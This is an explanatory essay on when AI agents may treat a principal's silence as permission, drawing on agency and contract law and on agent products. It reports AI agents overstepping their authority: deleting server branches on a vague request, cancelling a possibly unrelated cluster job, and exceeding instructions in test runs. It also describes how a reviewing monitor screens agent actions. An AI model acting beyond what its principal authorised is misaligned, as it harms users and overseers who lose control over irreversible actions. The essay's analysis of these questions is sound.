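# When an AI agent may treat a principal's silence as permission

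## The kinds of silence an AI agent meets

An AI agent is a system, usually a large language model with software around it, that uses tools to act for a person or an organisation. That person or organisation is the agent's principal, a term from the law of agency for someone on whose behalf a human representative acts. When agents edit files, send messages or make purchases, they often reach a step on which the principal has expressed no choice, perhaps because the instruction left it out or the principal did not answer a question. A principal is silent, in this sense, when nothing they have done answers the question at hand. People disagree about when an agent may treat silence as permission, and the answer depends partly on the kind of silence.

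Suppose the manager of a small office tells an agent to tidy the office's shared drive. The agent finds a folder named "Old projects" that nobody has opened for four years, and messages the manager to ask whether it may delete the folder. She doesn't reply. She might be on a plane and not have seen the message. She might have read it and thought the answer obvious, or she might still be trying to remember whether the folder holds a contract the office needs.

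### How an agent acts and asks

A language model produces text and cannot act on files directly. To delete the folder, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes each call to a developer's own tools as a round trip in which the model sends a request, the surrounding application carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues from there. The model's information about the task is therefore limited to the text it receives. That text includes the principal's instruction, the results of earlier calls and usually a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can run to hundreds of lines. Coding agents do not show this prompt to the user, as the programmer Simon Willison points out, so the principal has never seen some of the instructions the developer gave the agent.

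A principal may receive two kinds of request while an agent is working. A permission prompt asks the user to allow or refuse a particular action, such as deleting a file. A clarifying question asks for a decision about the task, such as which database a new project should use. In Anthropic's developer toolkit, both go through the same function, which pauses the agent until the application returns a response, and the pause can last indefinitely. A rule in the software triggers the permission prompt regardless of the model's confidence, but the user gets a clarifying question only if the model identifies a need for one.

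Settings determine how often approval prompts appear. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a Manual mode that stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In its auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and the agent is encouraged to keep working without asking clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. Many agents also run unattended, overnight or on a schedule, so the software needs a rule for requests that no one will answer. Claude Code's non-interactive runs start in Manual mode by default and refuse any tool call that needs approval unless that approval was arranged in advance, while other products let the agent continue.

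### Five silences

The instruction to tidy the drive does not mention deletion. No instruction lists every step, so every agent meets this silence. The manager may not have known that the folder existed, or that the agent could delete anything. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report the conclusions of thirty experts who met in Valencia. They write that existing models treat consent as a single event, whereas one high-level task can lead to many smaller actions across several services. In their example, an agent trying to book a restaurant table gives the user's address to one provider. The booking fails, and the agent turns to a restaurant that the user might have preferred. By then the first provider has the address, a disclosure the user never considered when asking for a table.

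*Designing for Doubt* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of gap in an instruction. In a specification gap, the agent lacks a value that the tool requires. In an authority gap, the agent is about to make a binding commitment or a high-impact change without explicit authorisation for that action. The folder case is an authority gap because the agent has everything it needs to carry out the deletion except the manager's authorisation.

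Silence means something different once the agent has asked about the folder, because by asking, the agent has marked the matter as open. The manager may not know that there is a question or how long the agent will wait, which varies by product. In OpenClaw, a personal agent that people can reach through Telegram, Discord or Slack, a question expires after 900 seconds (15 minutes) by default, so a manager in a twenty-minute meeting could miss it altogether. According to OpenClaw's *Ask user*, the tool then returns the status "no_answer" and the agent continues on its best judgment. OpenClaw's guidance also limits questions to decisions that belong to the user, so if the agent follows it, any question that expires is one the agent had already judged to be the user's to decide.

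Suppose instead that the agent announces that it will delete the folder at five o'clock unless the manager objects. She has an objection window, a stated period after notice in which she can stop the action. If she reads the notice, she knows what will happen if she stays silent, which she would not know from a bare question. But she may not read it, or may not know enough about the folder to see a reason to object. Her coworkers, whose files may be in the folder, may receive no notice; Jenkins and colleagues make the general point that consent is not always individual. Jules, Google's coding agent, works in a similar way. It shows the user a plan before it writes any code, and if the user navigates away, it eventually approves the plan itself, on a timer. Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* presents this as a convenience. The stakes are modest, since Jules works on a copy of the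 code in a virtual machine, but it approves the plan even if the user left the page to think about it.

A default is what applies if nobody chooses. Suppose the agent's set-up form has a box marked "Remove files unopened for three years" that is already ticked, and the manager submits the form without changing it. She may have overlooked the box or taken "remove" to mean "move to the archive", and people tend to keep whatever option a form starts with. *Designing for Doubt* observes that when an agent fills a gap with a default, missing information becomes an implicit decision on the user's behalf.

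A permission setting can itself be a default that nobody picked. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode by default and display a notice the first time this happens. This default may also protect the principal. In auto mode, the reviewing model ordinarily blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, which would cover "Old projects" on a drive without backups.

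The last kind of silence follows something the agent has already done. Last month the agent deleted three empty folders while the manager had the drive open, and she made no comment. She may not have noticed, or she may have seen that the folders were empty and not cared, with no idea that the agent might take her silence as permission to delete full ones. Anthropic has studied how people supervise Claude Code, and Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives the main figures. New users approve actions one by one and interrupt the agent in roughly 5% of turns, while experienced users more often let it run and interrupt in roughly 9%. Experienced users therefore watch at least some of the time, and their silence carries some information. But about nine turns in ten still pass without an interruption, and the figures do not separate users who looked and were content from users who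 were not watching. Among top users, the longest autonomous stretches last more than forty minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

### Why the agent often cannot tell them apart

The agent's side of the record varies from case to case, containing a question in one and a notice in another. The manager's side is empty in four of the five cases, and in the case of the ticked box it contains a value that looks exactly like a choice. Nothing in the record indicates why a person did not reply.

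Software can mark a silence, but the same marker may cover cases that a person would distinguish. OpenClaw returns the same "no_answer" whether a question timed out or was cancelled. Some programs go further and supply a reply for the absent user. When a question times out in the code editor Cursor, the editor reports to the model that the user deliberately skipped it. Cursor's makers acknowledged this behaviour in the forum thread *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*.

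People also judge a silence by its length. Four days without an answer may mean much more than four minutes, but a model can't tell the difference unless the software supplies the time. For *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built more than 1,800 conversations and varied the gap before the user's final message. They asked people whether the agent should check again with a tool or answer from what it already had, then compared the models' decisions with theirs. Without timestamps, the models did about as well as guessing, which scores 50%. With timestamps, none scored above 65%. The experiment tested stale information, not consent, and the models date from 2025, but an agent waiting on the manager also can't tell how long it has waited without timestamps.

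Long jobs bring another difficulty, because the record can outgrow what the model is able to hold and the software then compresses it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a boundary such as "don't push" stays in force only while the message that stated it remains in the transcript. If compression removes the message, an express prohibition has turned into a silence. (Anthropic advises users who want a hard guarantee to write a deny rule instead.)

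Long-term memory can produce the opposite error, in which an agent records a user's silence as agreement. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, gave two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, simulated conversations spread over several months. In some of these, the assistant proposed a standing arrangement, such as declining all future sales pitches, and the user moved on without responding to it. The agents did not store every such proposal, but 86 to 100% of the stored ones appeared in memory as confirmed information or as facts about the user. In the next session, the agent could not tell from those entries that the user had never responded.

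An explicit yes is not the normal case in conversation either. Chen and colleagues also examined 395 proposals about how to proceed that assistants made in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Users explicitly accepted 7.3% of them and did not take up 24.3% at all. In another 41.3% of cases, users carried the proposed activity forward without agreeing to it. In an example from the paper's controlled experiment, the assistant proposes to register the user for in-person sessions, and the user replies, "Email me the schedule and the address." That reply may well settle the immediate matter, but the user still hasn't said whether the assistant should always choose in-person sessions.

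### Weak and strong permission

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished weak from strong permission (*Norm and Action*, 1963, chapter "The Analysis of Norms"), which helps to locate the disagreement. An act has weak permission if the authority, here the manager, has not forbidden it. It has strong permission if she has also made it subject to a norm, which means, roughly, that she has considered the act and decided to allow it. Every strongly permitted act is therefore weakly permitted, but not every weakly permitted act is strongly permitted.

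Von Wright drew the distinction because nobody can list all possible acts. New ones keep appearing. He remarks that no one could get drunk before people had discovered how to distil alcohol. Any authority will therefore have never considered a great many acts. In his account, weak permission means only that the authority cannot accuse the agent of breaking a rule, so it is not a norm.

Strong permission can follow logically from other norms, so the authority need not have had the particular act in mind. If the manager orders the agent to empty the drive completely, she thereby permits it to delete "Old projects", even if she has never heard of the folder. Strong permission also comes in degrees. At the lowest degree, the manager only tolerates the deletion. She grants a right if she also forbids others to prevent it, and a claim if she orders someone to make it possible, for instance by giving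 the agent access.

A principal can try to close the gaps in advance with a general rule. "Whatever I have not forbidden is permitted" is consistent, and it turns every weak permission into a strong one. The reverse, "whatever I have not permitted is forbidden", leads to a contradiction, because if the manager has permitted neither deleting the folder nor leaving it alone, the agent must do neither. Von Wright avoids this by forbidding only the *doing* of what she has not permitted, so the agent may always leave the folder alone. Claude Code has settings that resemble each workable rule. One refuses every call that would otherwise prompt the user, unless it was approved in advance, and another runs almost every call immediately.

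The manager has not forbidden the deletion in any of the five versions of the example, so the agent has weak permission in all of them. The dispute is about when weak permission is enough for the agent to act, and what else the agent needs when it is not.

There are four main views on whether silence gives permission. The strictest is that it never does, so the agent needs an affirmative instruction, meaning something the manager said or did that expresses a choice about the deletion. The second is that the task itself carries implied authority, so permission to tidy covers any unnamed steps a reasonable agent would take it to include. The third, deemed consent, is that silence permits the deletion once the manager has had notice and a fair chance to object. The fourth is that her silence is evidence of what she wants, which the agent has to weigh along with the harm of a mistaken deletion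 and the burden of asking again.

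## The view that silence never gives permission

On the strictest view, the agent may not delete "Old projects" until the manager has said or done something that expresses a choice to delete it. The length of her silence makes no difference, and neither does a notice that the deletion is coming. The main argument is that people should not have to act to stay free of something they never agreed to. If silence counted as agreement, anyone could create work for people by making proposals, and they would have to read and refuse each one just to keep things as they were. People who were ill, travelling or overworked would end up agreeing to the most. Agents make the problem worse because writing a notice takes them almost no effort, and an agent could send the manager forty in the time she takes to read one.

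The view has a drawback, since some people who stay silent would gladly have said yes. This drawback arose in an English contract law dispute about a horse.

### Felthouse v Bindley

The leading case is *Felthouse v Bindley*, decided by the Court of Common Pleas in 1862. Paul Felthouse wanted to buy a horse from his nephew John, who was about to auction his farming stock. After they discussed it in December 1860, the uncle thought he had bought the horse for £30, but the nephew wrote on 1 January that his price was 30 guineas (£31 10s). The uncle replied the next day, offering to split the difference at £30 15s and adding, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine".

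The nephew never answered, but he told the auctioneer, William Bindley, that the horse was already sold. Bindley forgot and sold it on 25 February with the rest of the stock, for £33. He wrote to the uncle the next day to apologise. The day after that, the nephew also wrote to the uncle and described the horse as "the one I sold to you". The uncle sued Bindley for conversion, which means dealing with someone else's property in a way that violates their rights. To win, he had to show that the horse was his on the day of the auction. At trial he won £33.

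The Court of Common Pleas overturned the verdict. Mr Justice Willes held that the uncle had no right to impose a sale on his nephew merely because the nephew did not write to refuse. Willes accepted that the nephew "in his own mind" meant his uncle to have the horse at £30 15s. But the nephew had not told his uncle so or done anything to bind himself, and the uncle could still have withdrawn the offer. The letter of 27 February came too late. Willes also gave a second ground, unrelated to silence. A sale like this one needed written evidence, part payment or delivery before a court would enforce it, and he thought a letter written after the auction could not retroactively affect the auctioneer. A higher court upheld the decision in 1863.

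Critics have pointed out that the rule protected the nephew, who did not want its protection. The uncle's barrister had already argued that the nephew assented when he spoke of the horse as sold and told Bindley to keep it out of the auction. C. Miller revived the argument in the *Modern Law Review* in 1972 and concluded that the court got the case wrong, although a judge in *Fairline Shipping v Adamson* later doubted his approach. Even Mr Justice Keating, who agreed with Willes, said that a dispute between the uncle and the nephew would probably have raised some difficulty.

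The criticism barely weakens the strict view, because speaking to an auctioneer is an act. If the nephew accepted the offer, he did so through what he told Bindley, and his failure to answer the letter contributed nothing. An affirmative instruction can also be given through conduct. But the case shows that the other side may not know about the conduct. The manager might tell a colleague that the old folder can be deleted, and an agent that sees only its own messages would still have no instruction from her.

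### The general rule and the unordered parcel

Article 18(1) of the United Nations convention on the international sale of goods (CISG) states the rule: "Silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance." UNCITRAL (2004), the UN's trade law commission, collected court decisions on the article. The words "in itself" matter because past dealings between the parties or trade customs can give silence a meaning.

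The person making the offer cannot create such an exception alone. Schlechtriem (1998), in *English Commentary on the UN Convention on the International Sale of Goods*, explains that silence indicates assent only in combination with additional factors. Writing in the offer that no reply means yes is not enough to bind the other side. The uncle did this in his letter, and an agent does the same when it tells a manager who never agreed to work that way that it will delete the folder at five o'clock unless it hears otherwise.

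Unordered goods put more pressure on the recipient, who already has them in the house, perhaps with a bill. Using them might also look like acceptance by conduct. *Mailing of unordered merchandise* (39 U.S.C. § 3009), a U.S. provision from 1970, removes both worries. If a business mails goods without the recipient's prior request or consent, the recipient may treat them as a gift and keep, use or discard them without owing anything. The sender must enclose a clear statement of these rights and may not send a bill or a reminder. Free samples and charity mailings are lawful, but the recipient may treat those as gifts too.

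The result is much the same under European law. Under Article 27 of the Consumer Rights Directive (*Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2011), consumers don't have to pay for unsolicited goods, digital content or services, and their failure to respond is not consent.

These laws go further than *Felthouse* by placing the loss on whoever acted without asking. Under the American statute, even using the goods creates no obligation. If the same approach applied to an agent, the manager's continuing to work in the tidied drive would not count as approval of last month's deletions.

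### What Planet49 had ticked

European data protection law does not count silence as consent. Article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Recital 32, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, excludes "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity". The main judgment on pre-ticked boxes is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Planet49* (2019).

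In September 2013, the German company Planet49 ran an online lottery. Entrants gave their names and addresses on a form with two checkboxes. To enter, they had to tick the first, agreeing that sponsors could send them offers by post, telephone, email or text message. The second box, for agreeing to cookies, was already ticked. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer, and these would let Planet49 track entrants' behaviour on its advertising partners' websites. Entrants who did not want the cookies had to remove the tick.

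The German Federation of Consumer Organisations sued Planet49. A higher regional court in Frankfurt sided with the company on the second box, reasoning that users would realise they could remove the tick and that the text beside it was clear enough. This reasoning presents the opposing position fairly, since the entrants had notice and an easy way to object. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the rules.

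The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the pre-ticked box did not produce valid consent. It reasoned partly from wording, since an "indication" of someone's wishes points to active behaviour, and the data protection directive that the GDPR replaced also required people to give consent "unambiguously". EU lawmakers had also amended the cookie rule in 2009 to require users' consent, whereas the original text gave them a right to refuse.

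The court's other reason applies more directly to software agents. It said that in practice nobody could objectively determine whether a user who left the box ticked had agreed, because the user might not have read the text or even noticed the box. The ticked box on the office manager's set-up form has the same problem.

Planet49 also argued that entrants did act, because they clicked the button to take part. The court answered that consent must relate specifically to the use of data in question, so a wish to enter a lottery does not show a wish to accept cookies. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advised the court, had taken a stricter line in his opinion. He argued that pursuing an activity online and giving consent cannot be part of the same act, and that consent must not appear secondary to the activity. Planet49's entrants are a better comparison for an agent's principal than the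 nephew who ignored a letter, because they wanted something and asked for it.

### Refusal as the default in computing

Computer security reached a similar rule by thinking about mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists eight design principles for protecting stored information from unauthorised use, including one called fail-safe defaults. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reprints the page for a university course in computer security. (In the paper's glossary, a "principal" is the one who receives authorisation, almost the reverse of its meaning in agency law.)

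Under this principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, a system denies access by default and grants it only under conditions that justify it. The alternative is to allow access by default and list the cases to refuse. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer the first approach for two reasons. The designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and it is safer if nobody has access to those. Also, a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to keep someone out, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in one that lists exclusions tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

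Nobody has thought properly about a folder like "Old projects". If the agent wrongly leaves it in place, the manager will see a cluttered drive and can tell the agent to finish the job. But the office may not discover a wrongful deletion until someone needs the contract inside.

Anthropic built a comparable rule into Claude Code's auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewing model treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as "unauthorized until the user says otherwise", even if the action is related to the user's goal.

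The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because an agent could use it to argue for its choices, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. Anthropic also tested a reviewer that saw tool calls without the user's messages, and it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A reviewer that applies the strict rule therefore needs the principal's actual words.

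According to Anthropic, the request "clean up my branches" does not authorise a batch deletion. A branch is a separate line of work in a software project, and copies of it may exist both on a programmer's machine and on a shared server. In a similar case from the company's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match their names and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic would now block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies.

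The agent in that incident had decided what "old" meant, which copies the user had in mind, and that cleaning up meant deleting, though the user had not specified any of this. Under the rule, the agent can still list the copies and ask about them, and a reply such as "yes, delete those six from the server" would authorise the deletion.

The reviewer treats "Can we fix this?" as a question. The agent may explain that restarting a server would solve the problem, but the user has not yet told it to restart anything. Many people use the same words as a polite order, and an agent following this rule will misread them. They then have to send one more message, but if the agent took a question as an order, it could make a repair nobody requested on a system other people were using.

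Even a clear order can omit the crucial detail. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a user wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to cancel it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but the agent had chosen the target, and the job could have belonged to someone else.

A chain of agents can also hide who made a choice. When one agent delegates work to another, its instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so everything in it looks authorised to the second agent. Anthropic therefore runs the check when the work is delegated, while the reviewer can still compare the task with what the user asked for.

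Auto mode applies the rule only to some actions. Tools that only read or search run without review. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect them later through version control. If fixing "this" means changing a line of the project's source code, the edit goes through however the user phrased the question. The reviewer checks the remaining actions, such as shell commands and changes outside the project, and sometimes mistakenly treats the user as having consented.

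### A principal has already asked for something

The comparison with contract law has a weakness, because the manager wants something from the agent. The recipient of an unordered parcel never wanted anything from the sender, and John Felthouse had no obligation to his uncle, so the rule simply left him free to sell his horse. If the agent stops at every step the manager did not mention, she will not get a tidy drive, and she will spend her afternoon answering questions. She also has less reason to fear that the agent will exploit her silence, since it is supposed to be working for her, while the uncle was bargaining for himself.

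Courts and legislators have kept much of the rule even for people who had already asked for something. UNCITRAL records that courts apply article 18 to proposals to change an existing contract as well as to new offers. Perales Viscasillas, in *Modification and Termination of the Contract (Art. 29 CISG)*, likewise concludes that silence alone does not amount to acceptance of a change, though certain circumstances can alter that. In a 1996 decision in UNCITRAL's digest, from a commercial court in Zurich, a seller sent more goods than the contract called for and proposed a different price. The court held that the buyer accepted the larger quantity by taking delivery, but did not accept the new price by staying silent.

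Consumer law has a similar rule for purchases. Under article 22 of the European Union directive, a trader needs the buyer's express consent for any payment on top of the price of the main item. A buyer who was charged extra for not rejecting a default option can get that payment back. For example, buying a flight does not count as consent to insurance that the website added to the basket.

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained in *Planet49* that a provider does not need consent to store information that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. Consent is also only one of the grounds on which EU law permits the use of personal data. Lawmakers could define consent narrowly because they allowed some storage and use of data without it.

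Together, these rules support a narrower version of the strict view. The principal's request covers what she asked for and the steps needed to do it. Her silence does not extend it to a second purpose, a new price or an unrequested extra. The agent may list the folders in the drive because it cannot tidy the drive without doing so. It may delete "Old projects" only if she says yes, because it could move the folder to an archive instead.

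The narrower version also suits dealings with outsiders. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, discusses European law on agents that accept offers online. The software has no legal personality, so any consent must come from a person, and the agent's click binds the user only within the authority the user gave it. A purchase beyond that authority generally can't be enforced against the user, unless the seller can rely on apparent authority, meaning the agent appeared to have permission. Sellers therefore have their own reasons to want evidence of what the principal actually authorised.

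### The steps nobody names

The main objection to the strict view is that no instruction lists every step. "Tidy the drive" does not mention opening folders, comparing dates or creating a place for invoices. If the agent asked about each of these, the answers would also be incomplete. "Put the invoices together", for example, does not specify an order. The problem is worse when nobody is there to ask. In auto mode, the agent responds to a refusal by looking for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the software prompts the user. In an unattended run there is no user to prompt, so the software ends the process.

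A defender can reply that the view only requires permission to come from something the principal expressed, which can be a general statement rather than a list. An order to empty the drive gives strong permission, in von Wright's sense, to delete every folder on it. The manager could also write a rule, such as "delete anything unopened for three years". Rida describes digital credentials that could show a seller this kind of authority, for example a statement that an agent may spend up to €100 on someone's behalf. The buyer who issues the credential doesn't need to foresee each purchase.

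General permissions also have limits. Users of Claude Code can write rules that always allow certain commands. When they switch to auto mode, narrow rules stay in force, but Anthropic suspends the broadest ones, such as unrestricted access to the command line. Many users had set up those broad rules for convenience while approving other actions by hand. In auto mode, those rules would let the most dangerous commands bypass the reviewer. The reasoning resembles the specificity requirement in *Planet49*, in that permission given for one arrangement does not automatically carry over to another.

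The reply works less well for useful steps that the user's words do not cover. Creating a folder called "Archive" is neither part of what "tidy" means nor strictly necessary, yet few managers would want to be asked about it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, which Levchenko reprints, limits each program to the privileges it needs to complete its job, but someone still has to decide what the job needs. Auto mode avoids this difficulty by basing permission on consequences, and lets the agent make reviewable edits whether or not the user's words covered them. A strict defender could answer that users who turn on auto mode accept this arrangement, but that answer covers only people who chose the mode themselves.

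The view also assumes that refusing is safe. It usually is when an agent needs access to a file, and it is for "Old projects", which has sat untouched for four years and can wait until the manager lands. Refusing is less safe when an agent has moved half of a shared database to a new server and reaches a step nobody mentioned. Stopping there may leave the manager's colleagues with two incomplete copies, which she hasn't agreed to either.

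## The view that a task carries permissions nobody stated

On the second view, whoever gives an agent a task also permits the steps it requires, including steps nobody foresaw. An agent limited to the steps named in its instruction would be close to useless. The manager could write a longer instruction, but deciding what should happen to each folder is most of the work she wanted to hand over.

Businesses have the same difficulty with human representatives. According to a law textbook from Lumen Learning, businesses could not use representatives efficiently if express authority were the only kind. Describing the duties would take too much effort, and outsiders would be reluctant to deal with someone whose permissions might not cover the deal. For example, a stationery shop would want to see a list of an office assistant's permissions before selling the assistant folders on the firm's account.

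### What a representative may take as authorised

American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that courts widely follow, though no legislature enacted it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the official wording of its main sections. Under § 2.01, representatives have actual authority if, when they act, they reasonably believe that the principal wishes them to do so, based on the principal's words and conduct towards them, which the Restatement calls "manifestations".

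The belief must therefore rest on something the manager conveyed to the agent. If she only privately wants "Old projects" gone, her wish gives the agent no authority. She need not have thought about the folder, as long as she said something that would lead a reasonable person in the agent's position to conclude that she wanted it gone.

Under § 3.09, authority ends once circumstances arise from which the representative should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer assent. Suppose the manager did tell the agent to delete everything old, and the agent then opened the folder and found the office lease, which has three years left to run. She has said nothing new, but the agent can no longer reasonably believe that she wants the folder deleted.

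Under section 2.02, an agent's authority covers what the principal's words designate or imply, along with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of a mechanic asked to repair a customer's brakes. The customer does not need to authorise the use of a half-inch socket or the direction in which to turn it, but has not authorised a research laboratory for new braking technology. Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, and an auctioneer may accept bids.

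The same text includes a case in which the implied permission did not cover what the agent did. In *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), a lawyer who handled a client's tax and estate planning signed an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form and would have replaced the client's right to go to court. The court held that the lawyer had no authority to sign it, since planning someone's estate does not involve giving up that right.

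For the agent on the shared drive, listing the folders is necessary and creating one called "Archive" is incidental. Implied authority therefore easily covers the archive folder, which was a problem for the strict view. Deleting "Old projects" is a harder case. It isn't necessary, since moving the folder to the archive would also leave a tidy drive, and whether it is incidental depends on what people who tidy office drives ordinarily do. Most would delete a duplicate or a temporary file without asking, but a sensible assistant would hesitate to delete four-year-old project documents, which might include contracts or belong to a colleague.

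If an agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning takes priority over the one a reasonable person would give it. If the manager once explained that by "tidy" she means "throw out anything we don't use", the agent may delete the folder. It is then inferring permission from something she said, which is easier to defend than inferring it from her failure to complain about earlier deletions. She could also approve the deletion afterwards, which lawyers call ratification, but the agent cannot count on that when it acts.

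The agent's access to the drive doesn't establish that it may delete the files there. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which found that agents exceeded their instructions in 19.2% of test runs, distinguishes being able to delete files from having permission to delete them. Similarly, a mechanic who has the keys to a customer's car can drive it to the coast, but having the keys doesn't give him permission to.

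### When an instruction has two readings

"Tidy" can mean "put in order" or "clear out". Under § 44 of the Restatement (Second) of Agency (1958), if an instruction is ambiguous because of facts the representative has no notice of, the representative may act on a reasonable reading, even if the principal meant something else. But under comment c, a representative who should realise that the instruction could have conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act and must ask the principal for clearer instructions.

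The Supreme Court of Missouri's decision in *R. Rowland & Co. v. Leahy* (1978) depended on the limit. In July 1972, David Leahy told his stockbroker, Leonard Betz, to buy 1,000 shares of Occidental Petroleum. Trading in the shares had stopped, and Leahy wanted to buy once the market opened. Betz placed an order at 9:18 the next morning, while trading was still suspended. Buyers who ordered during the suspension paid a single "pool" price of $18.25. When the firm telephoned Leahy shortly after trading resumed, the shares were selling for $16, and he refused to pay. The firm later sold them at $13.25 and sued him for the loss.

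Leahy said he had meant Betz to wait until trading resumed and then buy at the market price. The court did not need to decide that this was the only possible reading, because Betz should have noticed that the instruction could be read two ways. By going ahead without asking, he took the risk of misreading it, so his firm bore the loss.

In *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970), decided by the Arizona Court of Appeals, the ambiguity appeared only after the instruction was given. William Gardenhire and his former wife had sold some land to buyers who were paying in monthly instalments of at least $200. He told the title company handling the money to pass his share of each $200 payment to his former wife, as support for their three children. In 1963 the buyers paid off the remaining $9,749.31 in a single payment, and the company sent it to her without consulting him. A year later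 he discovered that the children were in foster care.

The court held that the company had a duty to call him before paying out the money. His instruction was clear enough while payments arrived monthly, but became ambiguous when more than four years' worth arrived together. An agent could face the same problem if the manager had told it to delete one outdated price list each month and it then found a folder of two hundred.

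A principal can also lose under this rule. The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) held that when a representative acts on a reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous instruction, the principal bears any resulting loss, even if the principal meant something else. People who give vague orders therefore have a reason to be clearer, provided the representative had no cause to notice the vagueness.

The agent in the shared-drive example asked the manager whether it could delete the folder, which is good evidence that it noticed the task could be read in more than one way. Under comment c, her failure to answer leaves the agent without authority to delete it. The implied-authority view therefore gives the same result here as the strict view, although it starts from a much broader idea of what she permitted.

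The result is different for the half-moved database. Section 47 of the same Restatement covers unforeseen situations in which the representative cannot practicably reach the principal, and it allows the representative to do what he or she reasonably believes necessary to prevent substantial loss to the interests in his or her care. An agent that cannot contact the manager could finish copying the database, or restore the original, if leaving it divided would damage the records, but the emergency would not justify deleting a folder that has sat there for four years.

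In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turn comment c into a standard for AI agents. They observe that every instruction rests on claims. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes there is one such reservation, and "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty" states that the folder has nothing in it. Under their standard, an agent may act only if each claim meets one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it is true, the user has settled it in reply to a question, or the agent discloses the doubt while the action can still be undone. If the agent can check a claim itself, it should do so before asking the user.

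Experiments by Zhao and colleagues show how much what an agent "should realise" depends on what its tools return. When a search displayed one matching record and a count of two, 23 of 36 earlier models went ahead in more than half of their runs. Only six did so when the search displayed both records. Three newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, never went ahead in either case. But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of a second, the newer models acted in at least 93% of runs. A human representative with the same information would have had no notice of the ambiguity either.

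Zhao and colleagues also added a line to the prompt that limited the agent to what the user's words authorised. This cut the rate of acting in the counted-record condition from 54% to 9%. But it also made most of the earlier models noticeably less likely to act when only one record matched and there was nothing to ask about. Defenders of implied authority would expect this from a strict rule.

### Who should have to speak up

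Contracts also leave gaps, and courts fill them with default rules. Many of these rules are majoritarian, meaning they supply the term most parties would have wanted. If a buyer and a seller agree to the sale of a hundred chairs without setting a price, American sales law generally supplies a reasonable one.

But if a buyer and seller fix the price and leave out the number of chairs, a court will not supply a reasonable quantity, and the buyer cannot enforce the deal, an outcome hardly anyone would choose. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner called such rules penalty defaults in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), and argued that lawmakers should sometimes choose a term the parties do not want so that at least one of them has a reason to speak up. The buyer and seller can easily write down the number, which a court would have to guess.

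Ayres and Gertner apply the idea to *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late in delivering its broken crankshaft for replacement. The court held that the carrier did not owe the mill's lost profits because it had no reason to foresee them. A mill owner who wants to be covered for such losses has to tell the carrier what a delay would cost. If carriers were liable by default, an owner with a lot to lose might keep quiet, since a carrier that knew the risk could charge more. The court's default disadvantages the party with the information, who can avoid it by disclosing.

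The manager and the agent each have information the other lacks. She knows which clients might come back and may remember where the signed contracts are. The agent knows that it is about to delete a folder, how many files are inside and whether the drive has a backup. *Hadley* put the burden of disclosure on the mill owner, who would suffer the loss, but he knew that he was sending a crankshaft. The manager does not know that the folder is in question, so she has no reason to mention the contract until the agent raises the matter.

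Suppose that nine managers in ten would be happy for the agent to delete such a folder. A majoritarian rule would permit the deletion, and the tenth manager would lose her contract without learning that there had been a decision to make. A penalty default would deny the agent permission until it told her what it planned to do and what it knew about the folder, so that she could add what she knew. The extra message is worthwhile before an irreversible deletion, but the majoritarian rule is better for a step like creating an archive folder. The default should therefore depend on the consequences of the step and on how much the agent knows about them that the principal does not.

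Agency law has something like a penalty default for conflicts of interest. Under § 8.06 of the Third Restatement, a representative who would otherwise breach a duty of loyalty can rely on the principal's consent only after disclosing the material facts, unless the principal has indicated that they already know them or don't want to. If an agent recommended paid storage sold by its own developer, the manager's agreement would count for little under this rule unless she knew about the connection.

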